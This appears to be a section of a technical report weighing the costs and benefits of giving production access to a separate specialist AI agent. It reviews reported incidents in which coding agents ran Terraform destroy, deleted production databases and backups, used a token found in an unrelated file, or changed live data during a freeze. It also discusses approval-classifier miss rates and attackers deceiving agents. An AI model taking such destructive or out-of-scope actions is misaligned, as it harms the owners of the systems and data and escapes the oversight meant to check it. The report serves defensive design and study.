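A fifth accident happened even though the developer had chosen the tool and the agent was using it for its normal purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Alexey Grigorev wanted to host a new website on the same AWS infrastructure as his course platform. Claude advised against this, but Grigorev wanted to avoid the cost and effort of keeping two setups.

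The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases. Terraform keeps a state file that records everything it manages. Grigorev had forgotten to supply this file, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and then uploaded the missing file. The agent began working from the file and ran Terraform's `destroy` command to start again. The file also covered the course platform, so the command removed both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and its snapshots. AWS support helped restore the data in about a day.

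An infrastructure specialist agent would have held Terraform and the AWS credential and received the same state file. Hiding the credential or having it expire after the task wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't steal it and used it during the task. The setup lacked a check on the action, such as deletion protection on the database or a person reading Terraform's list of planned deletions. In Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt*, Grigorev says he now reviews every plan and runs destructive actions himself.

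| Case | Credential | Cause | Control that would probably have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide Railway token, found in an unrelated file | The agent deleted a production volume while repairing staging | A token that worked only for domains or had expired, or a container that couldn't read the file |
| Prisma and Supabase, July 2026 | Direct production access, given by the developer | The agent named production as the disposable database | A read-only login, or a runner that applies only reviewed migrations |
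| Replit, July 2025 | Unclear | The agent changed live data during a freeze | No write access during the freeze |
| Kiro, December 2025 | The engineer's own role, which was too broad | Reportedly, the agent deleted an environment to recreate it | A narrower role for the agent, and a second person's approval |
| Terraform, reported March 2026 | AWS access through Terraform, given by the developer | The agent ran `destroy` on a state file covering two sites | Deletion protection, and a person reviewing the plan |

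Dividing the tools between two agents would not have been enough to prevent the accidents in the four cases where the source of the access is clear. The specialist would have needed narrower permissions than the original agent had, and at PocketOS someone would also have had to deal with the token in the file.

### What incident reports cannot show

The table's entries on controls are untested judgements about what would have happened. The PocketOS agent searched for a token until it found one that worked. If that token's permissions had been too narrow, the agent might have given up, asked Crane, or found another token.

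Most of the accounts also come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane had lost his data and contacted lawyers. Railway and Amazon were defending their services, and Prisma was introducing a new version. The accounts are most reliable where opposing sides agree, as Crane and Railway do about the token.

Incident databases don't solve this problem. The three reports listed in the AI Incident Database's entry on the Supabase case are the Reddit post and two blogs. One of the blogs dates the accident to early August, although Antipov had already described it on 30 July. The OECD's AI-written entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), states as fact that Kiro's unauthorised changes caused at least two AWS outages. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and that the second outage happened.

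The largest count comes from Cyera, a security vendor that sells products for monitoring AI agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* began with 7,246 records from incident databases, the OECD's trackers, research, the security press and practitioners. Cyera prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed them by hand. It counted 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026, including 188 in which Cyera says AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. In a separate post, Cyera describes the same 188 as cases that "hit production", which is a different criterion because an attacker can also damage production.

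Cyera puts 65 incidents in its deletion category and says that requiring approval for irreversible actions would cover most of them. The Terraform case is consistent with this. Cyera also claims that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but that is a judgement, and Cyera has a commercial interest in it because it sells such controls.

The count doesn't measure how often agents cause damage, because it doesn't include runs in which nothing went wrong. If the 65 deletions came from 10 million sessions in which an agent could change production, the rate would be 6.5 per million, and if they came from 100 million, it would be 0.65 per million. The records don't give the number of sessions, and they leave out accidents that nobody reported.

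Cyera acknowledges that its collection favours public and dramatic incidents and probably undercounts damage that leaves no trace. An empty database is hard to miss, but a shop could record its Swiss orders in euros instead of francs and not notice for months. The engineer who found the error might correct it without telling anyone outside the company.

The five cases also provide no comparison with teams that had already withheld production credentials from their agents. When a broker refuses a deletion, there is usually no accident to report. To compare the designs, researchers would need records of accidents and uneventful runs from teams using each.

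## What separation costs

Withholding production tools from the main agent adds overhead to every release, including the many that would have gone fine without the separation. OpenAI warns against splitting agents early, noting that it adds prompts, traces and approval points. The team would also lose information between agents and have more configuration to maintain, and the agent with the production tools would be an especially attractive target for attackers.

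### Context lost at handover

Suppose the shop has moved the deletion of the storefront column to a later migration, number 118, and its own code no longer reads the column. Early in the conversation, the engineer tells the main agent that the accounts department still uses the column for a monthly tax report. The main agent omits this from its request to the specialist. The specialist checks that the running version doesn't use the column, then drops the column. A single agent would have received the engineer's remark, though it might also have overlooked it.

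Surapani and colleagues describe how this happens. At each handover, an agent summarises the task, so the next agent gets only part of it.

Cemri and colleagues studied such failures in 2025 in 1,642 annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 kinds, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises as faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *ToMAS* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor specifications and coordination rather than weaknesses in the underlying model.

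Newer models still have these problems. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own container, documents and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. Several of the 20 kinds of failure they found could affect the shop:

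- Lead agents mostly contacted another agent when the task said that it held a missing document. Otherwise they often contacted nobody, even with a directory of agents available.
- Limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements disappeared or changed when one agent passed work to another.
- Lead agents submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.
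- No agent ever went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

The agents in this study worked for different people or organisations, whereas the shop's two agents work for the same company. But 374 of the scenarios were cooperative, so conflicting interests can't explain all the failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose problems, so they are a poor guide to how often a team like the shop's would fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) doesn't provide a failure rate either, because it examines only runs that ended with a wrong answer.

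The main agent could send more context, but a longer request has more room for injected text. A request that contains only a migration number is much safer, but it can't include a warning about the tax report. The migration file, which an engineer reviews, could instead list everything known to use a column. The production program could then block the column from being dropped until the list is empty. This would work only if someone remembered to add the tax report.

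### Tokens and delay

No one appears to have published measurements comparing how many tokens and how much time the same production task takes with and without a specialist agent. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and AI companies charge by the token.

Using a specialist doesn't necessarily take more tokens, because a model processes the whole conversation again at each tool call, and the specialist's conversation can start much shorter. Suppose the main agent's conversation contains 80,000 tokens when the release begins. If the main agent made ten production calls itself, it would process at least 800,000 tokens. A specialist that started with 10,000 would process about 100,000, plus whatever the tool results added, and the main agent would process about 160,000 to write the request and read the report. The saving in money would be smaller, since companies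 usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed. It would shrink further if the specialist had to read files that the main agent had already read.

A second agent is unlikely to do the shop's work better, though. According to *ToMAS*, simpler systems generally beat multi-agent ones when both have the same budget. Peters-Gill and colleagues found almost no difference in completed tasks when they divided an agent's tools, so the reason for using a production specialist has to be safety.

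The checks between the agents also take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a detailed check of a task's scope and delegation may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and that some workflows make hundreds of tool calls. At 100 milliseconds each, 200 checks would add 20 seconds. That delay could be a serious problem for a service handling many requests at once, but would hardly be noticeable to the shop next to a two-hour backfill.

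Asking a language model to approve each action costs more than running a rule in code. The models that Jing tested cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision, and the most expensive cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. The policy gate used no tokens, but it slowed down as its log grew. With 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after Jing improved the search.

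### Approval by habit

A specialist's few prompts help only if engineers read them, and people often approve prompts without much thought. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

To test how carefully people review prompts, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

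This supports the idea that people review prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. But even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. An engineer might be more careful with the shop's real orders than the testers, who had nothing to lose.

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Still, it suggests the shop should present the backup, migration and release together on one page, where the engineer can see what the whole release will do.

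Some users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule to allow certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for people who wanted to leave a long task running. In August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It still advises users to review high-stakes production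 changes themselves.

Auto mode is the new default and overrides the specialist's own permission setting, so the shop has another reason to require approval in the production server. The classifier may also block a legitimate release, because its default rules stop production deployments that the user hasn't authorised. The engineer asked only for the currency to be stored directly, and might have to say explicitly that the change should go live.

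Delegation also makes the classifier's task harder, because the main agent's request takes the place of the user's message in a subagent's session, so almost any task can look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the request when the main agent delegates it, and can block it then. A second check reviews the subagent's actions before its results return to the main agent, but it can only add a warning.

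### From false denials to interruptions

In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At a similar rate, a team that checks more actions would have more harmless ones blocked.

Suppose the shop's ten engineers have agents that make 2,000 harmless tool calls a day, 30 of them production steps. At 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block eight calls a day, and a production step about once every eight days. At the 11.1% that Jing measured for a gate with a sandbox, about 222 calls a day would be wrongly blocked, including three or four production steps. If the errors were independent, a release of six calls would finish without a wrongly blocked call 98% of the time at the 0.4% rate and 49% of the time at the 11.1% rate.

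These rates come from very different samples. A false denial also doesn't always interrupt the user. In auto mode, the agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking an action and can try something else. Claude Code resumes prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Gusto, a payroll software company, found a denial in about 10% of its auto-mode sessions, but that figure includes correct denials.

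A false denial during a production change can do more harm than one during ordinary coding. If the system blocks the release after the migration has run, the old code may keep running against a table it can't use. The shop's program should therefore check permission for both the migration and the release before starting either.

The shop can also limit the number of false denials by applying its strictest check only to production tools. At a false-denial rate of 11.1%, that would mean three or four a day instead of 222. A specialist agent makes this easy to configure, but the shop could apply the same rule to those tools in a single agent.

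### Upkeep

Microsoft recommends that each agent have a named owner and a written purpose. Surapani and colleagues would also record its permitted tools, its model, its sources of instructions and memory, whether it may create other agents, and which actions need approval. They classify each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A team that retires an agent should revoke its access but keep its records, in case someone later has to investigate what it did.

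Even without a specialist, the shop would have to rotate its database login, deploy token and snapshot key, wherever it kept them. The specialist adds another set of instructions, rules about who may call it, and another identity if the shop gives each agent its own. With short-lived tokens, the shop would have fewer secrets to rotate by hand, but it would have to maintain the server that issues the tokens and the rules for issuing them.

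The tools also change. The specialist's file in the shop's configuration allows `mcp__production__*`, which means every tool on the production server. If a developer added a tool for running arbitrary SQL, the specialist could use it without anyone editing that file. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend a new approval when a tool is added or its description changes. The shop should list each production tool by name, though it will then have to edit the file whenever it adds one.

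Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability requires configuration. Nobody appears to have published how many hours a team spends maintaining separate agents and their permissions. If the approved process takes too much effort, developers may run unregistered agents with their own keys. The team would then be maintaining a specialist agent while other agents could reach production without it.

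### One specialist or one for each operation

A specialist that holds every production credential is an obvious target. An attacker who deceived the shop's specialist could get it to run a harmful migration and release harmful code. If the specialist's snapshot key could also delete backups, the attacker could destroy both the orders and the copies needed to restore them.

The shop could use separate specialists for the backup, migration and release. If each permission to use a tool or call another agent counts as one grant, a single specialist requires three tool grants and one grant for the main agent to call it. Three specialists require the same three tool grants and three grants for the main agent to call them. They also require two read-only grants, because the migration specialist has to see which version is running and the release specialist has to see which migrations have run.

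| | One specialist, one server | Three specialists, one shared server | Three specialists, three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials an attacker can use through one deceived specialist | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Credentials exposed by one compromised server | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Credentials within reach of a deceived main agent, if the specialists obey it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialists and servers to maintain | 2 | 4 | 6 |
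| Grants to maintain | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The shared server matters because it holds the actual credentials. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile because a server can do anything its credentials allow. Separating the specialists while keeping all three credentials in one server would not contain an attack on that server. Three servers would help only if each ran under its own account or in its own container.

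More specialists also give an attacker more agents to try to deceive. If each agent had the same chance *p* of being deceived, the attacker would gain control of an expected 3*p* credentials whether one specialist held all three or three specialists held one each. Splitting the credentials would make it less likely that the attacker got all three, but perhaps not by much if the specialists used the same model and read similar text. No experiment appears to have compared these arrangements.

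Three specialists would also create more handovers between steps that depend on one another. The shop would probably do better to keep one specialist and restrict its snapshot key to creating backups. A deceived specialist could still damage the database, but it couldn't use that key to delete the backups. Someone would still have to check the key's permissions when the cloud provider changes them.

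### Measures beyond attack prevention

Surapani and colleagues propose judging least-privilege systems by the attacks they prevent, false denials, the burden on users, latency, fit with existing access systems, and whether the audit record stays intact. They say studies almost always omit the false-denial rate.

| Measure | Evidence from agents in general | Evidence from split agent graphs |
|---|---|---|
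| False denials | Anthropic: 0.4% of harmless actions | Safin and colleagues: 49% of legitimate tasks when a document contained a forged approval, 7% with a filter |
| Burden on users | Anthropic: 97% of prompts approved, 13.6% of dangerous commands caught | No separate figures for prompts from specialists |
| Latency | Betser and colleagues: about 1.85 times as long with AgenTRIM | Ji and colleagues measured performance and cost, with SEAgent's rules switched off |
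| Fit with existing access systems | Surapani and colleagues: ratings based on documentation | Ratings only, with no test of a working system |
| Audit | Jing: complete when actions ran one at a time, with losses when processes wrote at once | Shekkizhar and colleagues observed records that no longer showed who had authorised an action |

The evidence on false denials in split graphs is the most direct, but it comes from one small experiment conducted under attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide related evidence by counting the ordinary tasks agents failed to complete when defences were added. But an unfinished task isn't necessarily a false denial, because the model may have made a mistake.

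Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service in which one agent can call another. Amazon checks every call against its access rules, but the calling agent uses permissions attached to its role, which the system doesn't narrow to the user's task. A company could therefore fit its agents into its existing access system and still give them more authority than the task requires.

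Auditing agents' actions is already difficult before a team adds specialists. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They treat such surveys as indicative because the organisations behind them may have a commercial interest.

They also sketch a test that would measure false denials and excessive authority together. A main agent asks a specialist to write a report in one folder, and the specialist then tries to write a file elsewhere. The system has to allow the report and block the other file. The shop could run a similar test on staging whenever it changed its configuration, by requesting migration 112, which is approved, and migration 113, which isn't. The test would fail if the system refused 112 or applied 113.
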